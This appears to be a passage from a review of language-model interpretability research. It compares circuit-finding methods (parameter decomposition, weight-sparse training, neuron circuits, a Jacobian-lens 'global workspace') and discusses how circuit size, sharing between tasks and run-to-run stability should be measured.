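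This approach misses part of the computation. The full model's prediction loss is 2.71. When the researchers kept only pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the full model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. They also searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original output, which is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

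Many of the attention pieces span several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they direct attention to recent tokens. One head in this layer looks like a classic previous token head, but the pair has the same effect in other heads. When the researchers ablated the query pieces one at a time, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A circuit with heads as nodes would count this one mechanism several times.

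The researchers then looked at which pieces particular predictions use. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched again for important pieces, this time requiring only that prediction to survive, and kept 150. One path carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", through attention in the last layer. Another detects the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the search kept 160 pieces, of which 95 also appeared at the same positions in the first circuit. This gives an overlap of

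95 / (150 + 160 − 95) ≈ 0.44

The verb path appears in both circuits, but the path for femaleness appears only in the first. When the researchers kept only six pieces chosen for the prince, the model predicted "his" even for the princess, so masculine pronouns seem to be the default.

The circuit for closing an angle bracket in "< u , v >" has 158 pieces, most of which appear to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. Removing two MLP pieces reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, so these pieces seem to determine the type of bracket rather than whether to close one. The bracket circuit also uses a key piece in the last layer that helps move information from "princess" to "lost", so this general part serves two tasks with no obvious connection.

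The size of these circuits depends on how strictly researchers test them. Six pieces were enough to preserve "her" when everything else was removed at once. This circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model, but restoring a harmful combination of the excluded pieces reduced that probability to less than 0.0005. When the search included random combinations of excluded pieces, the resulting circuit had 14 pieces and failed the same test.

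Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much of the circuit literature has this problem, because researchers usually test only one way of removing the rest of the model. Their larger circuit isn't complete either, since harmful combinations reduced the probability of "her" to 0.443. They also haven't settled how severe the test should be. An adversary can sometimes exploit noise in parts that hardly matter in normal use, so requiring perfect robustness could make every circuit enormous.

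They also edited one piece as a practical test of whether it belongs to a single behaviour. They changed the direction that this emoticon piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. A standard fine-tuning method given 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the edit on nearby text but worse on text elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle nothing else.

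### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The L1 penalty in Shi and colleagues' five-rule networks had a similar purpose.

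The method uses tasks only after the model is trained. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. A node here is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Averaged over tasks, the circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on its task. This shows that the circuit is necessary for its task, but not whether deleting it would also damage other tasks.

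One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP block contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply Python lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the previous tokens and closes two lists if the average is high enough. One opening bracket among 4 tokens gives an average of 0.25, and so do two among 8, so a long nested list can give the same average as a short flat one. The model should therefore close some long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did when Gao and colleagues made the lists longer. Dense models of similar ability made the same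 mistake. The circuit thus predicted behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it, and possibly in models trained in the ordinary way.

Tasks still share parts after sparse training. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, and the task uses nine of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Some nodes have one meaning across all the training text, but others don't, especially in harder tasks. Concepts are spread over groups of nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

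*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models. It also cautions that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

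They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

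### Ordinary neurons and a shared workspace

A simpler option may be to use the model's existing neurons. Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be sparse, which would remove the need to train a replacement model. Li and Subramani's comparison of neurons with sparse features doesn't settle whether neurons are good enough, because the feature circuits were smaller but no more specific.

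*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for information that many tasks can use. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an internal activation affects what the model later outputs. The lens averages this effect over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The paper calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

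In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Circuits for these three questions could therefore share the parts that write "France" and differ in the parts that read it. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

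The J-space is therefore general but not necessary for everything, unlike the MLP blocks that Hanna and colleagues found in every task's circuit. It also doesn't match their division between formal and functional tasks, because they counted naming a capital city as functional, while simple recall still works without the J-space. The lens would probably miss shared components that have no associated words, such as those that direct attention to recent tokens.

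### Size, reuse and stability

All of these methods except the Jacobian lens favour small parts, so we would expect them to find parts smaller than tasks. It is better evidence that the parts reflect the model if they don't shrink when the method is allowed more of them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original allowance of pieces, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 each time (by a slightly different count from the one above). With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. Broad features had split into narrower ones, so two tasks could seem to share less only because the researchers had trained a larger transcoder.

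Parts that direct attention to recent tokens are active almost all the time, so finding them in two circuits shows little about how the tasks are related. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active only in particular calculations, so finding it in both sums and dates is stronger evidence of a common step. Neither finding shows how much worse the model would do on each task without the shared part. Measuring that would take an ablation test like Li and Subramani's.

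Repeated runs agree less on which parts exist than on how many there are. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method twice with different random seeds, matched every part to its closest counterpart in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction:

| Parts | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
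| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD pieces, direction read | 0.52 |
| VPD pieces, direction written | 0.48 |
| VPD pieces, both directions together | 0.28 |

Untrained VPD pieces scored 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for both together, so the trained runs agree far more than chance would predict. The usual transcoders, trained to match each layer, were more repeatable than VPD, but their features split more readily. The evidence for sparse training is thinner. Gao and colleagues found similar circuits for closing quotation marks in two sparse models, but compared them only qualitatively.

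Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case low agreement between runs wouldn't mean that any of them is wrong. It would still affect claims about shared components, because another run might divide the same weights differently. The overlap of 0.44 between the princess and prince circuits comes from one decomposition. Repeating the comparison over several seeds would show how much of that overlap comes from the model rather than from the particular run.
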